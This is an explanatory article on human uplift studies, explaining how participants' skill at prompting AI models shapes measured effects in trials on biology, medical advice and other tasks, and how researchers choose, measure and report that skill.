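# How users' skill at prompting affects measurements of what AI can contribute to their work

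## What an AI assistance study measures and where user skill enters

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Most are randomised trials, in which researchers assign participants by chance to work with or without the AI system, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The difference between the two groups is the uplift. AI developers and governments use these studies to judge what a system would enable people to do, in fields that range from software engineering to biosecurity, where the worry is that a model might help an untrained person do something dangerous. The result depends on both the model and the participants' skill at getting useful work out of it, which varies a good deal from person to person.

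The word "uplift" suggests that performance improves, but it doesn't always. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the term a misnomer for that reason, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect". "Uplift" is still used, so it has to cover zero and negative differences too.

### Two groups and a difference

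*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple randomized trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on a set of biology tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to a group with access to both the internet and large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The trial therefore measured how much LLMs help people who can already use a search engine, which is less than they would help people with no other resources.

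Random assignment makes the comparison fair. People who choose to use AI tools tend to be more technically skilled or more motivated than those who don't, so simply comparing users with non-users would mistake the effects of those differences for effects of the tool. Random assignment produces two groups that are similar, apart from chance differences, in skill, motivation and even traits nobody thought to measure.

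The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This result can be reported as a difference, a risk ratio or an odds ratio. The difference is minus 1.4 percentage points. The risk ratio is the first success rate divided by the second, which gives 0.79, where 1 would mean no difference. (The term comes from medicine, and "risk" here means the chance of succeeding.) The odds ratio divides the odds of success with LLMs, 4 to 73, by the odds without, 5 to 71, which gives 0.78. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare but differ more when it is common. If 60% of one group succeeded and 40% of the other, the risk ratio would be 1.5 and the odds ratio 2.25, so reading the odds ratio as "times more likely" would overstate the effect.

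A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. If a study were repeated many times, 95 in 100 of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. Hong and colleagues report an interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio of 0.79, so the data are compatible with LLM access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. It is accurate to say that the study found no significant difference, but this does not establish that LLM access made no difference.

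*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which 1,298 people in the UK were given short medical scenarios and asked to name the relevant conditions and choose a course of action. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users (interval 1.45 to 2.13), so uplift on that outcome was negative.

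### Where the user enters

The same trial shows how that could happen. When Bean and colleagues pasted the scenarios straight into the three models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants conversed with the models, a relevant condition came up in roughly 66 to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants included one in their final written answers in less than 34.5% of cases. The models date from 2024 and the percentages are dated too, but the outcome still depends on how people converse with the model and what they then write down.

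A person must first decide to ask the AI for help. Trials normally count everyone in the AI group, including those who hardly use the AI (an intention-to-treat analysis), so participants who ignore the tool pull the measured uplift towards zero. Use can vary enormously. Over eight weeks, participants in the biology trial used anywhere from almost no tokens (the word fragments in which LLM use is counted) to 1.4 million. The cost of asking can also affect the decision. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment that randomly varied this cost. People with the lower cost made significantly more requests, 6.67 on average. Bean and colleagues removed this decision from their trial by requiring at least one exchange per scenario.

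User skill also affects how the request is framed. Several of the medical participants asked mostly closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. Such questions narrow what the model can usefully reply.

The model's answer also depends on whether the user provides the facts of the case. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Files can also provide context. In the biology trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that participants may not know that a chat interface accepts photographs of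 their experiments.

After the first reply, the user can follow up or stop. In *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic counted how often 11 behaviours appeared in thousands of conversations with its chatbot Claude. Signs of gradual refinement appeared in 85.7% of them, and users who refined their requests questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times more often, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less ...*. These users had already chosen to use Claude, so the first figure probably overstates how often people in general refine their requests. Follow-ups also don't always help. In two of the medical transcripts, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail.

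The medical participants were notably bad at judging the models' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions on participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct. Someone who picked at random from the model's suggestions would have done almost as well. When asked to justify a choice, one participant said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

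Last, the user has to act on the answer. In the medical trial, this meant writing it down, but laboratory work has to be done by hand over days, and a person can recognise good advice and still fail to carry it out. Participants in both groups of the biology trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that some manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

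Users aren't responsible for every failure. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage to the same kind of chatbot in very similar words, and it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A trial measures how the person and the model perform together.

### Elicitation skill, domain skill and effort

Elicitation means getting a model to produce the most useful work it can, through prompts, follow-up questions, files, tools and the choice of model. Elicitation skill is how well a person does this and recognises which outputs to use. The literature has no settled name for this skill, but several papers use terms that mean roughly the same thing. Paskov and colleagues write "AI literacy", *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses "AI proficiency", and *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) uses "AI interaction competence", which it defines as framing precise requests,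 filtering and verifying the outputs, and refining through further exchanges.

Domain skill is what a person knows about the task itself, apart from any AI system. People confuse it with prompting skill because both matter at some of the same steps. Knowing which symptoms to mention takes a little medical knowledge, as does spotting a wrong diagnosis. Hong and colleagues note that their novices may have lacked the background to recognise an incorrect answer or to know what to ask next. People with only one of these skills can struggle, whether they are practised chatbot users without that background or experts who have never used a chatbot.

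There is some statistical evidence that subject knowledge and skill with the model are distinct. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, which infers a person's ability from which questions they get right and how hard those questions are, to estimate one ability for working alone and another for working with an AI. Treating these as separate fitted the answers better than treating them as one, by a margin about five times its statistical uncertainty. The two abilities may still be related, and the estimated ability to work with an AI is probably somewhat broader than elicitation skill. Still, the result is a reason not to use a test of subject knowledge to measure skill with the model, or the reverse.

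Effort may be a third source of the measured difference, since access to an AI may make people more motivated and keep them working for longer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends logging active time, idle time and the number of queries, and reporting results with and without an adjustment for time. The number of queries is also a poor measure of skill, since a person may send many because the earlier ones were badly worded. In the biology trial, heavier LLM use was associated with somewhat better odds of success on the one task where the researchers could test this, but the odds ratio of 1.39 has an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the association could be positive or negative.

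### Why the average depends on the sample

Suppose that researchers could sort users into levels of elicitation skill. The average uplift in a group is then a weighted sum:

average uplift = sum, over all skill levels, of (share of users at that level × gain at that level)

Suppose access to a certain model raises low-skill users' scores on a 100-point test by 5 points and high-skill users' scores by 20. If a research team recruits from the general public, where 20% are high-skill and the rest are low-skill, the average uplift is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20, or 8 points.

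A second team runs the same test with the same model, but recruits at a technology firm where 60% of users are high-skill. It finds an average gain of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20, or 14 points. The gain for each kind of user is the same as in the first study. Both teams did their work properly, and both averages are correct for the people they tested, although no participant in the first study gains exactly 8 points, since each gains either 5 or 20. With these figures, each additional ten percentage points of high-skill users raises the average by 1.5 points, and a team that recruited only high-skill users would report 20.

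Real users have more than two levels of elicitation skill, and the gain at a given level will often depend on domain skill as well, so a fuller sum would cover combinations of elicitation and domain skill. A harder, practical problem is that unless researchers measure skill beforehand, they see only the overall result, the 8 or the 14, and can't break it down by skill.

### When skill misleads and when it doesn't

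In the invented example, elicitation skill is a moderator, a characteristic that makes the effect of AI access larger or smaller. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names AI literacy and domain expertise as the strongest expected moderators. Confirming that expectation is hard because, by the same guidelines' estimate, testing whether an effect differs between kinds of people takes about four times the sample needed to test the effect itself. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that previous LLM experience moderated the effect, but their trial was too small to rule it out.

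A moderator does not bias a well-randomised trial. Random assignment puts high-skill and low-skill people in both groups in the same proportions on average, so the first team's 8 is a correct estimate for the population it sampled. Paskov and colleagues warn that AI literacy may distort the comparison if it is unevenly distributed or not controlled for. Random assignment mostly removes the need to control for it, and uneven distribution becomes a matter of chance imbalance in small samples.

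Suppose the AI group in the example has ten people from the general public. About one time in eight, four or more of them will be high-skill instead of the expected two, and the measured uplift, ignoring other noise, will be 11 or above. With 200 people in the group, the high-skill share will nearly always fall between 14% and 26%, and the uplift between about 7 and 9. Researchers with small samples can guard against this by measuring skill first and randomising separately within each level, which the guidelines advise for trials of fewer than 500 people. Hong and colleagues randomised separately only within morning and afternoon sessions, for reasons of space. They report that the baseline characteristics were well balanced.

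Researchers can also create an imbalance by giving only the AI group a course in prompting. The trial then measures the combined effect of the AI and the course. The biology trial avoided this by giving all 153 participants the same four hours of LLM training before randomly assigning them to groups.

User skill becomes a confound when a trial's result is used outside the trial. A confound is a factor that varies along with the one under study, so that its effect is mistaken for the other's. The claim "This model adds 8 points" already has this problem, because it credits the model alone with a result that depended on both the model and a particular set of users. Comparing results makes the problem worse. If the two invented teams had tested different models, anyone comparing 8 points with 14 would have concluded that the second model was much better, when the whole gap could have come from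 differences in the users each team recruited. Comparing results from different years raises the same problem, because people's familiarity with LLMs changes over time.

It can also happen within a single trial, if someone compares participants in the AI group. Nobody assigned people at random to upload images or send follow-up questions. Those who did either may also have known more about the subject or tried harder, so a better score among them doesn't show that the uploads or follow-ups produced it.

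The guidelines offer a sentence template that covers most of this by naming the population, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison condition and the period. The first team's result would read roughly: "Among members of the public, a fifth of whom were skilled at using LLMs, access to this model raised test scores by 8 points over internet access alone in the week of the study."

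## Choosing whose skill the result should represent

The uplifts of 8, 14 and 20 points in the invented example are each correct for a different group of users. Before recruiting anyone, a research team therefore has to decide which users its result should represent. The right choice depends on the decision the result will inform.

A study's result can represent typical users today, a defined group such as trained staff or a particular kind of attacker, or people who get about as much from the AI as anyone can at the time. A result for the most skilled users is called a ceiling estimate. The choice among these changes only the shares in the weighted sum given earlier. For typical users, the shares are the proportions of present users at each skill level, and for a defined group they are the proportions within that group. A ceiling estimate puts all the weight on the highest level.

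### Which decisions need which users

A health service deciding whether to recommend chatbots to patients this year needs to know how typical users fare. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues addressed this kind of question, and a ceiling estimate would have been misleading. People coached to describe their symptoms fully might well have done better than the control group, but most patients have had no such coaching. A regulator assessing the harm a product is causing now, or an economist estimating its present effect on productivity, also needs results from typical users.

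An employer that will train its staff before giving them an AI system needs to know the uplift for trained staff, which could be well above or below the figure for the public. A security agency may be worried about one kind of attacker. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors vary in their skill at elicitation, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in their computing resources. A useful profile of an attacker therefore states elicitation skill and domain skill separately, because "novice" alone could mean someone new to biology, new to chatbots or both.

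Attackers don't volunteer for studies, so researchers use stand-ins such as students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. In fields that don't involve attackers, researchers may still use stand-ins to save money. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of AI in legal work had recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

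A developer deciding whether to release a model has a harder problem, because people may use the model for years and will probably get better at using it. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. The longer a decision lasts and the harder it is to reverse, the more the skill of future users matters. Researchers can't test future users now, so a ceiling estimate is the closest substitute available today.

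### How a correct result can mislead

Suppose the developer in the invented example has decided to add safeguards if access to its model raises scores by 15 points or more. It tests the general public, finds an uplift of 8 points and releases the model without safeguards. Two years later, 80% of the public are high-skill users instead of 20%. The average uplift is now 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20, or 17 points, although the model hasn't changed. The study correctly measured the uplift for typical users at the time, but the developer was wrong to rely on it for later users.

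When the concern is misuse, the average can mislead even at the time of the study. A fifth of the public already gains 20 points. If one capable person is enough to cause serious harm, it is not very reassuring that most people gain 5. Paskov and colleagues make a similar point about policy, where decisions often depend more on rare or hostile behaviour than on average effects.

Researchers who run these studies have noticed the problem. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 of them and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, which ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Six of the studies were mainly about biology, and three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

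An anonymous interviewee, Expert A, said that people often conflate two questions. The first is how good people are at using AI for a task now. The second is how well they would perform if the developer launched the model and they then became much better at using AI over the next few years. Expert A said that people often want the second question answered in a safety context, and wished that studies would separate the two and explain clearly how to interpret their results.

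Expert L, the only interviewee from an AI company, expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, because that person wouldn't know how to use the tool. The same person might succeed after six months of learning. If this expectation is right, a study of complete novices mostly measures inexperience that a determined attacker could overcome in that time.

Expert D was thinking of changes that happen without anyone trying to learn. If researchers studied the same people again six months later, those people would be more familiar with LLMs and would perform differently. So an estimate for typical users can go out of date too, even if the researchers meant it to describe only the present.

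Sixteen interviews, 14 of them with people at US institutions, can't show how fast skill changes. According to the interviews, seven of the 16 studies aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse, yet the studies as a whole relied mainly on convenience samples, meaning people who are easy to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct outreach. There is no particular reason to expect these people to resemble the worst case.

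### OpenAI's choice in 2024

OpenAI faced this choice in an early study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which had 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered written questions, which biosecurity specialists marked without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study's design is more useful than its results.

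The researchers wanted the study to reflect the full range of what GPT-4 could do. They did not assume that participants would discover this on their own, so they trained everyone in elicitation. The training covered habits such as asking the model to work step by step, give evidence for its conclusions and indicate its uncertainty. The researchers also warned participants that models invent facts, and gave them time to practise and ask the staff questions.

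Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and with about 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects. The experts and students also used different versions of GPT-4, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.25 doesn't show that domain skill increases uplift.

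The training suits a ceiling estimate, but other parts of the design do not. Participants could ignore GPT-4, and a small but notable share of those who had it did so. OpenAI defended this as realistic, since a hostile actor might also wrongly dismiss LLMs as useless. That defence fits a study of how a defined group of attackers is likely to behave, but the training was meant to show what the model could do in capable hands. Participants also had only five hours, and their version of GPT-4 lacked web browsing and data analysis tools, which OpenAI acknowledged could have made it noticeably more useful. The result therefore describes people with more preparation than typical users but fewer resources than the best-equipped ones, which makes it hard to say which decision it should inform.

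### What rules and company frameworks require

The most detailed official text on the subject is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

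Appendix 3.2 of that chapter covers elicitation and reflects parts of all three targets. Signatories commit to using "at least state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation, which means getting a weaker performance from a model than it is capable of. This standard is close to a ceiling. Signatories must also at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios, who are a defined group, and match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools. These requirements are cumulative, so a developer whose risk scenario involves an unskilled attacker apparently can't use that as a reason to test with poor prompts.

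The appendix is less clear about studies with human participants. Its examples of elicitation are technical, such as giving the model more computing time, training it further or writing better prompts. But the Code counts human uplift studies as a form of model evaluation, so the appendix should apply to them too. Participants do much of the eliciting in these studies, so the natural reading is that they should be at least as good at it as the relevant attacker. The developer must decide how good that is, because Appendix 3.2 has no detailed description of the people who might misuse a model. The Code does describe in detail one kind of adversary who might try to steal a model: roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

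The Code also requires developers to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment. They must update the risk report for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access are unchanged. A developer could therefore skip an update while users were getting better at using the same model. A separate rule requires an update when changes in the model's use, or doubts about whether its tests reflect real conditions, materially undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. Growing user skill could qualify, though the Code doesn't mention it.

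Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, is more general. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) includes proper elicitation among the things that make an assessment valid. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that reports of studies with human participants state how much biology the participants knew and how much training or experience they had with the AI system. These details let a reader work out whose skill the result represents, though the recommendation doesn't cover whose skill researchers should choose.

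Developers' own thresholds have tended to specify only users' domain skill. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stricter protections meant for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain weapons capable of mass casualties. That phrase doesn't specify how well such people use chatbots.

Reports on individual models also often leave unclear whose skill the results represent. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined eight developers' biological risk testing and found that their published reports often omitted what kinds of elicitation the testers had used and whether these were sufficient. Expert D similarly complained to Paskov and colleagues that such reports often don't reveal whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week for the task. The Future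 of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what developers reported about models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. The practices it records include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cybersecurity tests, and scores that count a success if any of five attempts works. Both concern the testers' efforts to draw out the model's abilities, not the skill of human participants.

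Developers revise their frameworks often, so anyone judging a newer study should check the version in force when the study was run and look for separate statements about the assumed user's domain skill, elicitation skill, time and tools.

### The objection that nobody is that skilled

Part of the case for using ceiling estimates in release decisions is that some errors are worse than others. OpenAI argued that in tests of dangerous capabilities a false negative may be far worse than a false positive, because the tests are meant to give warning. According to the AI Security Institute, research indicates that elicitation techniques can improve a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times the computing power would. That figure comes from work on models, not trials with people, but it suggests that a test with poor elicitation may amount to a test of a much weaker model.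 The Institute also thinks that elicitation experiments may help to forecast future capabilities, although it describes this as an area of ongoing interest.

One objection to a ceiling estimate is that it describes unrealistic users. A study might take people who know no biology, select those with a rare talent for prompting, coach them for weeks and then report what they achieved as the risk from "novices". Hardly anyone who wanted to cause harm would fit that description, so policies based on the result could restrict a useful model with little benefit to safety. Paskov and colleagues warn that badly designed uplift studies can lead to unnecessary restrictions as well as to false confidence.

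A ceiling estimate from a trial with human participants partly answers this objection, because those users exist, but it is uncertain how many others are like them or could become like them. The combination of little biology and a lot of practice with LLMs wasn't especially rare even in OpenAI's 2024 study, in which around half of the students used LLMs every day, compared with very few of the experts. Daily use isn't the same as skill, though, and OpenAI found no effect of previous use on accuracy, although its groups were too small to settle the question.

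The objection is stronger when the ceiling comes from resources that no plausible user could get, such as a team of the developer's own engineers refining prompts for a single task. A sensible limit is what people could realistically attain. The Code's definition of model elicitation includes a similar limit, referring to the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". For a trial, this means choosing participants and giving them training, time and tools that the people of concern could obtain for themselves.

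The choice also depends on what the estimate is for. A ceiling estimate sets an upper limit on what present users gain, provided that better elicitation brings larger gains, but it doesn't predict what most of them will gain. Suppose the ceiling study in the invented example had found an uplift of 6 points, with an interval from 2 to 10. Even the most skilled users would fall short of the 15-point threshold on average, and the developer would have good reason to be reassured about that task. If the study had found 20 points, with an interval from 16 to 24, the developer would know that some people could exceed the threshold but not how many. It would also need an estimate for typical users and some idea of how quickly people were learning. A low ceiling is therefore more informative than a high one, provided that the whole interval is low. Finding no significant difference in a small study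 isn't enough to show that.

A ceiling can also be too low, because it represents the best elicitation at one date and people may discover better techniques later. Participants may also differ from real attackers in ways unrelated to prompting. Ho and Berg point out that trials may underestimate uplift because they are short and real attackers may be more motivated and persistent. Trials may also overestimate it if the task is too simple or the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. These errors won't necessarily cancel out, so a developer that relies on a ceiling estimate still needs a safety margin and a plan to test again.

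A large enough study could recruit people of all skill levels and report uplift for both typical users and the most skilled. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, so most were probably too small to do this with any precision. A team that can produce only one estimate should recruit the people most relevant to its decision. For a release decision, those are people who are good at elicitation, either already or after training by the team, and whose domain skill matches that of the people the developer is worried about. If the team recruited professional biologists to find people skilled at elicitation, it would no longer be measuring how much the model could help a beginner in biology.

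## Measuring how well a person uses a model

A team that wants to recruit people who are good at elicitation, or to report uplift separately for skilled and unskilled users, needs a way to measure that skill. Researchers can ask people about their experience with AI, test what they know about it, examine logs of how they use it, or have them do a standard task with a model and score the result. Each method is roughly more direct and more expensive than the one before it. There is little evidence on whether any of them predicts who gains most from AI access, and most of it comes from two trials.

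### Asking people about their experience

The simplest measure is to ask people how often they use chatbots or how good they are with them. This takes a minute, and researchers can ask both groups before the trial begins. But the answers depend on how well people can judge their own behaviour, and they don't seem to judge it very well. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, which they could do alone or with a chatbot. People who only predicted their choice said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, whereas a separate group who did the tasks used it for 47%. In another experiment, people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which could have been chance. These were predictions about easy tasks rather than reports of past use, but people who misjudge how much AI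 helps them may well misjudge how good they are at using it.

Stated habits can also differ from behaviour. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step work with little supervision) for a data-science task. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work. Liking AI is a weak indicator of skill at using it. In the trial of 179 students reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, those who preferred to study with LLMs tended to be better at using them, but the correlation was only 0.26. Preference therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in skill.

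Longer questionnaires reduce the effect of noise in any one answer by averaging over many items, but those items may cover the wrong things. *MAILS -- Meta AI Literacy Scale* (2023) describes a questionnaire that its developers tested on 300 German speakers in early November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Almost a fifth of them said they had never used AI in everyday life, in education or at work. Anyone using a scale from that period should check whether its items include what people now do with chatbots.

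Despite these problems, the largest trial to examine the question found that a self-report measure predicted uplift. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues) studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Some apprentices were randomly given ChatGPT Pro accounts, while the others worked without the internet, as they would in their official examinations. AI access raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points across three tasks, though the uplift would probably have been smaller if the control group had had a search engine. The gains were generally larger among apprentices whose self-reported AI literacy was above the median, while earlier education made no consistent difference.

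The difference came mainly from questionnaire items about using AI effectively, and much less from items about how the technology works. The median is for German IT apprentices, who may score well above the general public. Apprentices who rated themselves highly may also have been more confident or more interested in the work.

### Testing what people know about AI

A knowledge test doesn't rely on people to rate themselves, but someone can know what a hallucination is, or how developers train a model, and still write poor prompts. The apprentices' answers suggest that questions about how models work only weakly predict who will benefit from using them.

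*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) reports that trainees on a robotics course that included training for AI users did clearly better on quizzes after each unit (p = 0.0002 in the second cohort), but their scores on two AI literacy tests did not rise significantly (p = 0.165 and 0.28). The tests may have been too general to measure what the course taught. The first cohort also had only 13 trainees, so the tests could have missed a real improvement. Either way, a team that trains its participants shouldn't assume that a general literacy test will show whether the training worked.

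The trial with 179 students compared knowledge with skill more directly. The students spent three days teaching themselves about LLMs, either with the free version of ChatGPT or with any resources except LLMs, and then took an exam. How much they gained from ChatGPT varied significantly with their "AI interaction competence" (p < 0.05), but not with their grades (p = 0.59) or their scores on an earlier exam on the subject (p = 0.2). Students who knew little about the subject benefited more than others only if their AI interaction competence was high.

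The paper contradicts itself about how the researchers measured interaction competence. The description of the survey lists it among the things students assessed for themselves, but the results section calls it a skill inferred from behaviour, which students "were neither asked to self-assess nor tested on", so readers can't tell whether the result supports questionnaires or behavioural measures. The result is also weaker evidence for measuring elicitation skill separately than it looks, because one significant result and one non-significant one don't establish that competence matters more than prior knowledge. In addition, 20 students dropped out of the control group and 9 dropped out of the ChatGPT group, and the analysis covers only those who finished, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

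### Examining logs of what people do

Logs record what people typed, how many turns they took, which files they uploaded, how often they revised a request and how long they spent writing prompts. These records don't depend on memory or self-assessment. Most of them are ambiguous, though. An uploaded file shows that the user knew uploading was possible, but the lack of one may only mean that the task didn't need files. A revised request may mean that the user spotted a flaw in the answer or that the original request was careless.

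Time spent prompting has the same problem. On the simple tasks that Yu and colleagues set, people spent longer prompting (48.7 seconds) than dealing with the reply (37.6 seconds), and 41% of prompts were copied directly from the instructions. Copying may be the most efficient approach if the instructions contain everything the model needs, but it is a mistake when they leave out something that only the user knows, as with the medical participants who had to decide which symptoms to mention.

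Some researchers use a model to look for signs of skill in users' prompts. In *Use Me Wisely*, Ognibene, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) turned published prompting advice into a list of features and tested whether LLMs could detect them in prompts written by beginners. GPT-4 did well on most features, though older models were inconsistent. This makes it easy to check whether people follow the advice, but it doesn't show whether the advice helps with a particular task. Ognibene and colleagues stress that good prompting depends heavily on the task and the field.

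The AI Fluency Index measures 11 of the 24 behaviours in its framework. Anthropic could not observe the other 13 because they happen outside the chat. When Claude produced something such as a document or a piece of code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They may have been less careful, or they may have tested the code outside the chat. The Index contains no task results, so it can't show whether people who display more of these behaviours get better work out of the model.

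Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, tried to connect users' behaviour with their results. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the user's fluency in about 27,000 public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025, and used several models to look for signs that each conversation had failed. After they removed two large groups of unusual conversations, 64% of those rated highly fluent contained a sign of failure, compared with 24% of those in the lowest category. The highly fluent users attempted harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the lowest category. They also objected when something went wrong, which made failures easier to detect. When Potts and Sudhof adjusted for complexity, number of turns and subject, each step up their four-level fluency scale was associated with about 12% higher odds of success.

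The effect is small, and "success" here means only that the models found no sign of failure. The ratings of fluency and failure also come from the same text. A user who writes "that's wrong" looks more fluent and also makes the failure visible, so the method itself partly links the two ratings. The models also rated conversations rather than people, and the same person may be careful in one conversation and careless in the next.

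Such ratings can easily go wrong when people reuse other people's prompts, because a log doesn't show who thought of a prompt. One of the groups that Potts and Sudhof removed consisted of 4,335 conversations in which people had used versions of a prompt for the image generator Midjourney that was widely shared online. The model rated 98% of them as moderately fluent, although the technique seems mostly not to have worked.

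Logs are also limited in a trial because only the AI group produces them. Researchers can see how participants who sent follow-up questions scored, but they don't know what those people would have scored without AI, because they can't identify the people in the control group who would have sent follow-ups. They can avoid this problem by having everyone do a short practice task with the model before random assignment and using the logs from that task.

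### Why heavy use isn't skill

The amount a person uses a model is an unreliable measure of skill. Practice usually helps, and token counts are easy to collect, but people also use a model more when they are struggling. In the analysis by Potts and Sudhof, each extra turn was associated with about 21% lower odds of success, even after adjustment for task complexity. The extra turns needn't have caused the failures, because people have no reason to continue a conversation that succeeds at once.

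In the student trial, researchers randomly required some of the beginners using ChatGPT to study for four hours a day instead of three. Their average exam score was 0.37 out of 1, against 0.38 for beginners with the shorter requirement. The groups were small, so the extra hour may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't raise scores dramatically. People can also come to use AI more out of habit. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, while the others used it for 27.7%, although it saved no time on average.

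Whether heavy reliance counts as skilled also depends on what researchers score. In the data-science study, participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Shen and Tamkin's January 2026 study of 52 developers measured learning as well as output. According to Brosch and colleagues' summary, engineers who fully delegated their coding to AI became more productive but learned less. A developer who delegates everything might therefore look skilled if researchers count finished work, but not if they test understanding.

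### Giving people a task to do with a model

The most direct way to measure this skill is to give people a standard task, let them use a model, and score what they produce. But a good result may come from a person who would have done well alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) addresses this by using the item response approach mentioned earlier to estimate a person's ability alone and with an AI separately.

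In its simplest form, this approach says that a person's chance of answering correctly depends on their ability minus the difficulty of the question. Ability and difficulty share a scale of log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of success. Write θ for a person's ability alone, κ for their ability with AI and b for the difficulty of the question:

log-odds of a correct answer alone = θ − b

log-odds of a correct answer with AI = κ − b

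Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1. Ana has a θ of 0 and a κ of 1.5, so she has a 27% chance of answering correctly alone and a 62% chance with AI. Ben has a θ of 2 and a κ of 2.5, which gives him 73% alone and 82% with AI. Ben does better with AI than Ana does, but she gains 35 percentage points and he gains only 9.

It isn't clear whether Ana or Ben is better at elicitation. Ranking people by κ favours Ben, who is good at the problems anyway. Ranking them by κ minus θ favours Ana, but she may have gained more only because she had more to gain from any help. It is fairer to compare each person's κ with the average κ of people who have the same θ. Someone who does much better with AI than others who do equally well alone is probably good at using it.

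Riedl and Weidmann's own model is more elaborate and also includes changes in how a person behaves from moment to moment. They applied it to data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without help from an AI. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 23. People with high ability did best overall, but those with lower ability gained most, and AI was especially helpful on difficult problems. (The simple equations above don't allow for that, because they assume that a person's gain in log-odds is the same on every question.)

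Riedl and Weidmann also looked for traits that might explain why the two abilities differ. People with stronger theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and adapt to it, performed better when working with AI but not when working alone. The quality of the AI's answers also varied with how much a person used this ability at a given moment, which suggests that one short session may not capture someone's usual skill.

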